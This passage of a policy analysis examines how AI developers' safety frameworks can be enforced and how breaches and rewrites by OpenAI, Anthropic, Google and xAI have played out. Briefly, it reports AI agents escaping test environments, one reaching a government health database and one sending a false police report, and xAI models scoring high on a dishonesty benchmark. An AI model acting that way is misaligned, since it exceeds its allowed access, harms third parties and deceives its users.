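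The memorandum contains no penalty for a breach. The Attorney General would probably ask the court to order OpenAI to keep its promises, such as letting the committee approve a release. The Attorney General agreed not to oppose the restructuring on the condition that the information from OpenAI was accurate, and reserved all other rights. If OpenAI had lied about the committee's powers, the state could argue that its consent no longer held, though a court would be very reluctant to undo the restructuring of such a large company.

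Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. He said nobody had pushed back. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had any staff of its own, and its members serve part-time. By September, with less than two months left before the deadline, OpenAI had also not named the second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. That commitment has a date and a state official can enforce it, unlike a vague promise in a framework.

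### Contracts with users and staff

A framework could also bind a developer if it formed part of a contract. For that to happen, the developer must have offered to follow it in exchange for something, and the other party must have accepted.

Ordinary users would struggle to enforce a safety framework as a contract. Passengers made a similar claim against Northwest Airlines after it gave their records to NASA despite a privacy policy on its website. In 2004, a federal judge in Minnesota held that the policy was a general statement and not a contract, and noted that the passengers did not claim to have read it. Later courts have sometimes treated privacy policies as contracts, especially when the terms of service refer to them. But terms of service usually state that they are the whole agreement, and a user who got past that would still have to prove a loss. Shortening a pathogen test, for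 example, would cause no loss to a subscriber who uses the chatbot for recipes.

Staff have a slightly better argument, because California courts sometimes treat an employer's written policies as part of the employment contract. A researcher might have turned down another job because the developer promised to delay any model that failed its safety tests. But the promise would have to be clear enough for staff to rely on it as a term of their employment, and most framework commitments concern models rather than working conditions. The employer can also change its policies. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), California's Supreme Court allowed a company to end a written job security policy of indefinite length after a reasonable time and with reasonable notice, as long as staff kept the benefits they had already earned.

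Large customers are in a much better position because they can negotiate. A bank or a government department could insist on a clause requiring the developer to follow the framework in force on the day of signing, report any breach within a week, and refund part of the price if it did not do so. The customer could then enforce the two-week test without proving deception, and the developer couldn't avoid its obligations by publishing a weaker framework. Such a clause would probably do more for the public than most routes described here, although the customer could waive it for a discount.

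### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* is based on the same general law as California's suit against OpenAI. They are seeking a court order but no money. Claims Journal reported that the order would bar the companies from further developing products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

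The nonprofits argue that the companies' business practices are dangerous and create a public nuisance. Their case does not appear to depend on any breach of a framework. They begin with the Hugging Face intrusion and list other incidents, including an AI agent that gained access to an Australian government health database and another that sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia. They then quote the companies' leaders on the risk of catastrophe. They also cite Anthropic's amended registration statement, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That warning protects Anthropic against claims by its investors, but the nonprofits, who want to stop the company's work, are using it as evidence.

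On this theory, a developer that followed its framework perfectly could still lose. The nonprofits say that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm, and that no industry has the right to regulate itself when its products are this dangerous. The developers will probably cite their frameworks as proof that they do have a plan. Breaches could then weaken that defense, because a framework that a developer doesn't follow is poor evidence that it has the danger under control.

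First, the nonprofits must show they are entitled to sue. Anyone could once bring a case under the Unfair Competition Law, but in 2004 California's voters restricted private suits to people who had lost money or property because of the practice they were challenging. An organisation can sometimes meet this test by using its own resources to respond to the practice. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court let a doctors' group sue an insurer because the group's staff had spent time helping doctors deal with the insurer's policy. The work had to serve the group's existing mission, and time spent preparing the lawsuit did not count.

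The four nonprofits could try to show that their staff put aside other work to respond to escaped AI agents. The developers may answer that these groups campaign about technology anyway, so the incidents created no extra work for them. The 2023 decision makes the nonprofits' position reasonable, but even if they can sue, they are asking for an extraordinary remedy: a halt to development at five companies. A judge who accepted that the incidents were a nuisance might instead order better test environments or outside supervision.

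Someone trying to enforce a particular framework would do better to find a customer who had paid because of it. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), people had bought locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts. California's Supreme Court held that buyers who would not have bought the locks without the label had lost money, even if the locks worked. A business that chose a model because the developer advertised two weeks of outside testing could make the same argument. It could seek a refund and a court order, but not the civil penalties available to the state.

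The customer might also be able to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law for a violation of SB 53. California courts generally let private plaintiffs base such claims on another statute unless the legislature has ruled that out, and SB 53 does not expressly do so. The customer could then ask a judge to order the developer to run the missing test, but would have to show that the breach had cost them money. That would be hard if the developer had never mentioned the test to its customers.

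## What has followed breaches that no law covered?

Before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a developer that missed a voluntary safety commitment risked little more than criticism. In the best-documented cases from 2024 and 2025, watchdogs, journalists and politicians complained, but there is little evidence that customers left. The companies sometimes published the overdue document or changed their rules.

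### Anthropic's late tests

Anthropic discovered its own breaches, including finishing tests three days late, and defended most of them in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). It wrote that staff used the three extra days to improve the tests, that the tasks they substituted without updating the policy gave a more accurate result than the originals, and that its models were still far enough from the thresholds.

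In the same announcement, Anthropic replaced Sam McCandlish with Jared Kaplan as Responsible Scaling Officer. It did not present the change as a penalty, and McCandlish stayed on as chief technology officer.

After the disclosure, readers in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, went back to the old policy to work out what it had required for tests of autonomy. One called the text "a bit confusing".

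### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's case concerned promises it had made to governments, which were separate from Google DeepMind's own safety framework. Google and other companies promised at the White House in July 2023 to publish safety reports on all major public releases that were more powerful than the state of the art. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and in Seoul in May 2024.

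In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes how a company built and tested a model. It told reporters on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google still had not published the report a week later.

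Google published a six-page card on 16 April. It told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager". The card did not mention outside testing until 28 April, when Google added a reference to unnamed "third party external testers", according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. A longer report followed in late June.

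In August, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that the lawmakers asked Google to publish its reports on a set timeline and to name its outside testers. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that testers including the UK AI Security Institute had checked the model. Time magazine reported that the institute received the model only after its release.

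Google could argue that its late report still kept its promises, because the pledges that Nolan and Kahn quote set no date for one. Even PauseAI accused it only of violating the "spirit" of one Seoul commitment by publishing late. That defence is weak, because a risk report is much less useful once the public has had the model for three weeks. A stronger accusation is that Google broke its Seoul promise to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders help assess its models. In April it left direct questions about this unanswered, though a one-sentence answer would have kept the promise.

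Other developers acted similarly. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research weeks after releasing the product and declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's.

### xAI's missed deadline and missing report

xAI (2025) published a draft framework in February 2025 and wrote that it planned to release an updated version within three months. The Midas Project, the watchdog that later accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, noticed that the deadline of 10 May had passed, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, also reported the lapse, which xAI had not acknowledged. The finished framework appeared on 20 August, 102 days late.

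This might not be a breach on a lenient reading, because the draft described the date as a plan. But xAI had also signed the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised a framework by February. That month, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the sixteen original signatories, including xAI, Meta and Mistral, had not fully kept their Seoul commitments.

In July, while its framework was overdue, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. It had promised in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and the results of its risk assessments. The company did not answer Nolan's questions for *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless".

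xAI published a model card for Grok 4 in August, together with the framework. The delay may have concealed a more serious problem. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the AI Lab Watch blog, Grok 4 had no meaningful guardrails when it came out. The post's author found that the model still answered a direct request for help making a nerve agent after xAI said it had added safeguards, and then stopped doing so about a week later. A report in July would have had to describe those safeguards or leave a conspicuous gap.

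### A limit that xAI exceeded within a week

In its August framework, xAI (2025) required a model to have a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK before release. MASK is a test of 1,000 questions that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model, which xAI released anyway. This is the clearest breach of the period because both the limit and the result come from xAI's own documents.

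xAI did not acknowledge exceeding its limit. It wrote that it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". The AI Lab Watch post replied that the limit had no exception for coding models. xAI does have a possible defence elsewhere in the framework, which allows that the benefits of some kinds of release may outweigh the risks a benchmark identifies. But xAI didn't cite that clause in the model card, and the framework's only example is a release to trusted parties who would use a model for defence.

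The next model's results were mixed. xAI's September *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives a rate of 47% when the model reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't. xAI found that adding a short instruction to be truthful cut these rates to 21% and 54%, but it deployed the model without one and recommended that developers worried about honesty add it themselves. xAI had written in its framework that it directly instructs its models not to deceive users, so it appears to have departed from the framework twice with this release.

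Neither result shows that the models were dangerous. The AI Lab Watch post argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk and that a 50% limit would be far too lenient anyway. That makes the breach less alarming in itself, but a company that exceeds a lenient limit within a week gives outsiders little reason to trust it to keep a stricter one.

xAI (2025) published a new framework on 30 December, written to comply with SB 53. If xAI now exceeded a release limit in that framework with a model large enough for the law to cover, California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

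| Case | Commitment | Who noticed | Company's answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests, 2024 | Test every three months by set methods | Anthropic | Published the lapses and judged the risk minimal | Longer testing interval, clearer text and better tracking of compliance |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Report publicly on major models | Journalists, then PauseAI and UK lawmakers | Denied breaking its commitments | Short card after three weeks; longer report in June |
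| xAI's framework, 2025 | Updated version within three months | The Midas Project | No acknowledgement when the deadline passed | Published 102 days late |
| xAI's Grok 4, 2025 | Disclose capabilities and risk results | Journalists and outside researchers | No reply to Fortune; an adviser said tests had taken place | Model card in August |
| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, 2025 | Release only below 50% dishonesty | AI Lab Watch | Said the result was not a serious concern for a coding model | Model stayed available; the next one exceeded the limit in one mode |

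xAI's public position has since improved. In xAI's *Trust & Safety*, the company says it publishes detailed model cards for each of its frontier models.

### Did anyone act on the complaints?

Criticism hurts a company when someone acts on it, for example by cancelling a contract or resigning. The Fortune articles on Google and xAI quote many critics but mention no lost customer, fine or dismissal. But the articles appeared within days or months of the events, too early to report slower effects.

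At least two large distributors continued to offer xAI's models. Microsoft offered xAI's coding model to its cloud customers, and Microsoft's *Grok Code Fast 1* referred them for details of the risks to xAI's model card, which contains the 71.9% result. Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* lists several later versions of Grok. These listings don't show how many businesses read the card and bought something else.

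The best evidence that such breaches hurt the developer concerns staff. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on how to control very advanced AI. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic that month. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never supplied the promised share. The four years had not run out, so in theory OpenAI could still have supplied it, but it had disbanded the team. Losing a senior researcher to a competitor is a setback, though Leike's complaints went well beyond this one promise.

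Investors' reactions are harder to isolate. The share price of Google's parent company moves for many reasons, and xAI was privately held in 2025, so it had no daily share price.

The 60 UK lawmakers put pressure on Google through an open letter, which was not a government action. Bankston had argued in April 2025 that if companies kept falling short, lawmakers would have to write transparency rules they couldn't shirk. California enacted SB 53 five months later. The timing doesn't prove that these lapses caused the law, since lawmakers had other reasons to pass it. If the lapses did contribute, they led to a burden on every large developer, including those that had published on time.

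### Scoring companies on their promises

Individual scandals are a poor guide to how often companies keep their commitments, because whether one comes to light depends on who happened to be looking. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) were more systematic in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 signatories, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 75.6%, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

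The average score was 53%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies did worst on securing model weights, where eleven of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two different averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%. Its company scores support the lower one. Three companies met two of the three indicators, and the remaining two must have met one each:

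(3 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (16 × 3) = 8 ÷ 48 ≈ 17%

A zero means that the researchers found no public document showing that the company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, and may have good reasons not to publish details of its security. The scores can also be too generous. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they didn't make any. Meta got credit for working with two charities to protect children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

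Such a score can also go out of date quickly. The evidence for Google's 77% ended three months before the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent conduct. For the summer edition, published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June, and the institute averaged their grades. Five companies also answered its survey.

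| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. The institute criticised its framework because no procedure connects exceeding a threshold with the decision to release a model. That is a fair description of what happened with Grok Code Fast 1. xAI also failed to answer the survey for the first time since the index began.

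The index grades safety practices in general rather than how often a company keeps its promises, so a company could follow a weak framework perfectly and still earn a poor grade. But the reviewers did consider the reliability of commitments, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused mainly on their criticism of the leading companies for weakening earlier pledges.

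Both scorecards depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute writes that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also can't easily tell whether a company has taken few safety measures or just hasn't reported them, and it doesn't try to grade how well companies protect their model weights. If a manager secretly cancelled a required pathogen test and the model proved harmless, the company's grade would stay the same. The summer index came too early to reflect the Hugging Face intrusion in July.

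### Does it pay to disclose a lapse?

Anthropic disclosed that it ran its tests three days late. A competitor that ran its tests three weeks late and told nobody would have a cleaner public record. xAI also published the evidence against itself, the 71.9% figure, and critics of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex release relied on the company's own safety report. Executives who notice that these disclosures gave critics their evidence may well decide to publish less.

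Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic, which published its lapses, has the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, and xAI, which has said much less about its own, has a failing grade. But this comparison is partly circular, because ten of the index's 37 indicators are about sharing information. It shows that the reviewers reward openness in general, but it can't isolate the effect of admitting a breach.

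How a company discloses a breach probably matters too. Anthropic named the rules it had missed, explained why it thought the risk was small and described what it would change. Outsiders could disagree with its judgment but could see that someone was checking. xAI published a number without mentioning that it exceeded the company's limit, so readers had to find the breach themselves. xAI still drew the criticism that comes with disclosure, but gave readers little reason to trust it more.

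Silence also protects a company much better when nobody is expecting a disclosure. Google couldn't hide a missing model card, because journalists and researchers expected one with every major release. A late round of tests is much easier to hide, even from scorecards. Wang and colleagues gave companies no credit for practices they didn't document, but no scorecard can penalize a lapse that nobody knows about. Requiring companies to publish the planned and actual dates of their tests would make late testing much harder to hide.

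Since January 2026, disclosing lapses has also carried a legal risk, because a large developer that published a list like Anthropic's could be admitting to violations of SB 53. If California's Attorney General fines the first company to report a minor lapse voluntarily, others will have a strong reason not to report theirs.

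## Can a developer avoid consequences by rewriting its framework?

A developer writes its own safety framework and can breach only the version in force at the time, so it can often avoid a breach by dropping a commitment before having to keep it. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice requires anyone outside the company to approve the change.

Rewriting a framework avoids a breach only if the new version takes effect before the developer releases the model. Suppose a framework requires two weeks of testing. If the developer cuts the requirement to three days on the third day of testing and then releases the model, it has followed its framework. If it releases the model first and adopts the new rule a day later, it has already committed a breach, and California could still seek a penalty. The case could depend on the company's record of when the new version took effect.

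### Who can change a framework, and how fast

| | Who approves a change | Deadline for publishing it | Must the developer give reasons? | Wait before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The day it takes effect | No, only a record of the differences | None |
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework of April 2025 | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | None stated | Not stated | None |
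| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 | Not stated in its review clause | None stated | Not stated | None |
| SB 53 | The developer | 30 days after a material change | Yes | None |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Five business days, to the AI Office | Yes | None |

None of these rules exempts a model that is already in testing, so a developer can shorten a test while it is under way.

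Anthropic has the strictest approval rule of the three companies, because its executives can't change the policy without the board. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to update the public text before a change took effect, but since February 2026 publishing on the same day has been enough. At OpenAI, a proposed change goes through the same process as a decision to release a model, so the executives who want to release a model can also change a rule that would prevent it, subject to oversight by a board committee. Google DeepMind commits to reviewing its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate.

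A published list of changes helps only if it is complete. Mowshowitz warned readers in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* not to rely on the list OpenAI attached to its 2025 revision, because it left some changes out.

SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The change can take effect before it is published. A developer could adopt a weaker rule on 1 March, release a model under it on 5 March and publish the new text on 31 March. Until then, its website would still show the old rule.

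A court might not accept this. The developer would argue that the law allows 30 days for publication because changes can take effect before they are published. The Attorney General could reply that the law binds a developer to the framework it has published, or that leaving the old text online was a misleading statement about compliance. A cautious developer would publish the new framework before the release.

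The Code of Practice limits the content of a change in only one way, by requiring signatories to keep their frameworks at least "state of the art". A company that fell well behind its competitors would therefore depart from the Code. This limit is weakened because the state of the art depends partly on what leading developers do. If they all dropped the same safeguard, each could cite the others as evidence that its framework was still state of the art.

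The 30-day rule also covers only the framework a company maintains for SB 53. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses its SB 53 duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so even a major change to the policy alone would not normally trigger the rule.

### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

Anthropic changed its framework on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves several of the company's earlier commitments into the second group.

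| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models that help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic must have its "ASL-3" protections against misuse and theft | Anthropic will maintain or improve these protections |
| Safeguards that aren't ready | Use equally good interim measures, or else withdraw the model, delete its weights or pause training, depending on the risk | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
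| Models that dramatically speed up AI research | Security against theft by states, at minimum | Security of roughly that level becomes a recommendation to the industry |
| Models that could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher | Show that the risk from misaligned models is acceptable | Threshold removed; a similar argument becomes a recommendation at other thresholds |
| Reports of noncompliance | Periodically publish information about them | Anthropic "may" give public notice of a serious confirmed case |

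The change that matters most for a breach is that version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework has no general equivalent of the concrete consequences in version 2.2. Version 2.2 set out what would happen if a model needed ASL-3 protections that were not in place, up to deleting the model's weights. Anthropic expected to need such steps rarely, since interim measures would usually be enough.

The change in the last row also makes breaches harder to see. Anthropic had promised to release some information about internal reports of possible noncompliance, but it made that release optional. In the same revision, it strengthened reporting inside the company, for example by adding quarterly updates to the board on every report.

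Anthropic's main reason for the new version is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic's announcement also gave three practical reasons. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had passed a threshold. Governments had acted more slowly than it hoped. And some of the protections it had expected to need might be impossible for one company to provide alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

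Anthropic acknowledged that it could have made compliance easy through how it defined the protections for its higher levels, which it had never fully specified. It rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy. That deserves some credit, since a quiet weakening would have been much harder for outsiders to notice than an open change.

### The case against the change

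Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate protections would have attracted intense scrutiny and perhaps a government response. Now Anthropic can publish a report that calls the risk unacceptably high and explains why it is releasing the model anyway. Williams and Freund doubt this would cause the same reaction.

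They also describe a loss of trust. Many people had understood the pause as a firm promise, and Anthropic did not correct them. But a footnote in version 2.2 let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. To do so, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. In 2023, the exception had covered only an "extreme emergency".

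Williams and Freund nevertheless ended up more positive than they began. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause in practice, and that it was better to admit this than to maintain a promise it would not keep. Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place, and its new risk reports also cover some models that only its own staff use. But Williams and Freund wanted more commitments that didn't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. They also warned that other companies might copy the weaker promises without the added transparency.

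The timing supports a less generous reading. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. Version 3.0, released two weeks later, removed the threshold.

This is close to changing a rule just before it applies, but Anthropic gained less from it than one might infer from the dates. Reaching the threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which the company already had, and a written argument that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. Anthropic had just published a report on that risk for Opus 4.6. It gained more by avoiding the requirements of the next threshold, where version 2.2 called for protection against theft by states. Anthropic said openly that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels.

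### Small changes can matter too

A developer can also weaken a commitment by changing a definition. Anthropic did this on 14 May 2025, when it narrowed the list of people whom its ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing a model. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders.

Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that would-be weapon makers were more likely to get past a public model's safeguards than to steal one. The argument is plausible. But outsiders can't tell whether the company's security could yet stop a sophisticated insider, and if it couldn't, the old wording would have put Anthropic in breach on the day of the release.

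Anthropic has also redefined its threshold for AI that automates AI research. In version 3.0, a model reached the threshold if it could compress two years of earlier progress into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) followed 37 days later and specified that the threshold would be reached if models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress ran at double the rate expected without AI's help. In July, Anthropic made the second test stricter by also requiring progress to be double the fastest sustained rate it had seen before AI contributed much.

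Suppose AI once improved by 10 points a year without AI's help. Other sources of progress have since slowed, so without that help it would now improve by only 5 points a year. AI tools bring the rate back up to 10.

- Version 3.1: the rate must reach 2 × 5 = 10 points, so it is high enough.
- Version 3.4: the rate must also reach 2 × 10 = 20 points, so it is too low.

Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect AI dramatically accelerating its own development, and that steady progress doesn't show this. The clarification is reasonable, but it also weakens Anthropic's commitments by making the threshold harder to reach. The threshold determines when Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report and when its remaining promises to delay apply.

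Anthropic published five versions of its framework between 24 February and 8 July 2026, compared with four in the previous two and a half years. Some changes made the framework stricter, such as giving the Trust power to approve outside reviewers. Frequent revision suits a fast-moving technology, but an employee or journalist who suspects a breach now has to check which version was in force at the time.

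### OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI said the stronger measures it announced that day were part of a broader tightening of standards, not only a reaction to the Hugging Face incident.

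The announced changes were stricter and expensive, so OpenAI probably wasn't only trying to escape its obligations. Its new monitoring checks every token, or fragment of text, that a model processes, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. According to Constantin, the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed.

OpenAI's difficulty was that it rewrote its framework late. It judged Astra to be at the Critical level under the existing framework, although it had written that it expected to update the framework first. Critics can call this a missed commitment, while OpenAI can answer that "expect" was a forecast, not a promise.

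OpenAI announced its guidelines on safety documentation and its November procedures in separate posts. Announcing rules this way lets a company act quickly, but it can leave outsiders unsure which rules belong to the framework and bind the company. If OpenAI dropped its monitoring rule next year, it might not have to amend its framework.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Some frameworks let a developer lower its safeguards without rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, and it must announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. As The Decoder noted, it must also conclude that the adjustment would not raise the overall risk. Goldman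 and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, found experts divided over the revision, which also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This exception is broader than OpenAI's, which applies only if a competitor makes a dangerous release.

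Anthropic's current clauses about competitors mostly add to its safety obligations rather than relax them. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong case for safety, it must match their overall standard and delay its own models until it does. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it but need not delay anything.

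OpenAI starts from the stronger safeguards and needs evidence before it can relax them, whereas Anthropic starts from weaker commitments and has to strengthen them only if there is evidence for doing so. A company rarely knows much about its competitors' security, and this uncertainty makes OpenAI more likely to keep the stronger safeguards and Anthropic more likely to keep the weaker ones. Each company assesses the evidence itself.

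### Do penalties lead developers to promise less?

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own promises gives it a reason to make fewer promises and word them vaguely, and a larger penalty strengthens that incentive. In the worst case, companies that promised nothing face no penalty while those that promised the most are punished.

At SB 53's current level, the fine alone should have little effect. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that it will miss a commitment and a 50% chance that California will then find out and win the maximum penalty for one violation:

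0.10 × 0.50 × $1,000,000 = $50,000

A large developer would not rewrite its framework to avoid a $50,000 penalty. Its lawyers may worry more about the cost of a lawsuit and what internal documents might reveal. A penalty can also make a developer's promises more valuable, because customers have more reason to believe a commitment that is expensive to break.

The frameworks that companies revised after SB 53 became law in September 2025 provide some evidence that companies put fewer promises in documents they can be fined for breaching. OpenAI and Anthropic now keep their legal duties in separate documents, and OpenAI's, published in May 2026, leaves out the Preparedness Framework commitments that Not For Private Gain identified. Anthropic's move towards safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" fits the same pattern.

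But developers were weakening their promises before the law passed. OpenAI added its clause about competitors in April 2025, and Anthropic narrowed its security standard that May. Lawmakers had already debated similar bills, so the companies may have anticipated penalties, but neither gave this as a reason. A document explaining how a company complies with a law would also naturally be narrower than the company's full policy.

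Comparing frameworks from before and after September 2025 can show which commitments disappeared but not why, because during the same months models became more capable, competition intensified and the federal government turned against regulation. Only a handful of companies are large enough for the law to apply, so there is no good comparison group. A better study would count specific commitments, such as deadlines and required tests, in each company's legal and voluntary documents over several years. If promises became vaguer only in the documents where breaking them carries a penalty, the argument that the law caused the change would be much stronger.

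Version 3.0 shows that the burden of keeping a promise can influence what a developer promises, even when no law imposes that burden. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on it, argued that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because the required protections or pause would be so burdensome. A legal penalty could create the same incentive.

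### Ways to limit rewriting

A legislature could set minimum requirements that no company can remove from its framework. SB 53 requires a framework to cover ten subjects but sets few standards for them. The law could require, for example, that outsiders test every frontier model for at least two weeks. A developer that deleted its promise of outside testing would still have to allow the tests, as would a competitor that had never made the promise.

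The law could preserve bad rules, such as the three-month testing schedule that Anthropic abandoned after a year. Anthropic's first policy also fixed how much computing power to use when drawing out a model's abilities, and the company concluded that such specific methods could quickly become outdated. Requirements to hold an outside test and publish the result should stay useful longer than requirements to use a particular technique.

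Outside approval would be more flexible. A regulator or an independent body such as Anthropic's Trust could review any change that weakens a commitment. The Trust can now only advise on policy changes. Anthropic wrote that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue for their systems' safety and which arguments are good enough.

However, someone would have to decide which changes weaken the framework. Version 3.0 removed some commitments and added others, and its new threshold for automated research is both clearer and harder to reach. Requiring approval could also discourage ambitious commitments, because developers have reason to avoid commitments they might not be allowed to withdraw.

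A simpler remedy would be to delay weaker terms until 60 days after publication and never apply them to a model already in testing. Stricter terms could apply at once. Under this remedy, the developer that changed its two-week rule on the third day would have to finish the test. The table shows how each remedy would apply to changes that companies have made.

| Change | Legal minimum | Outside approval | 60-day delay |
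|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic narrows its security standard, May 2025 | Would prevent it only if the law covered sophisticated insiders | Could prevent it | Old standard would apply to Claude Opus 4 |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | Would preserve only commitments the law also required | Could prevent parts of it | Old commitments would last until 25 April |
| Anthropic redefines its research threshold, July 2026 | Would prevent it only if the law defined the threshold | Depends on whether the reviewer considered it weaker | Old definition would last until 6 September |
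| OpenAI requires more monitoring, August 2026 | Could make the monitoring permanent | Not needed | None, because the rule is stricter |

A delay works best against last-minute changes, because a developer can get around it by planning ahead. Anthropic could have published version 3.0 two months earlier and had it take effect on the same day. But staff, customers and officials would have had those two months to object while the old commitments were still in force. A delay would also be only a small burden on an honest developer, provided that the law let it quickly correct any rule that would be dangerous to follow.

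## Can a framework with no stated consequence be told apart from advice?

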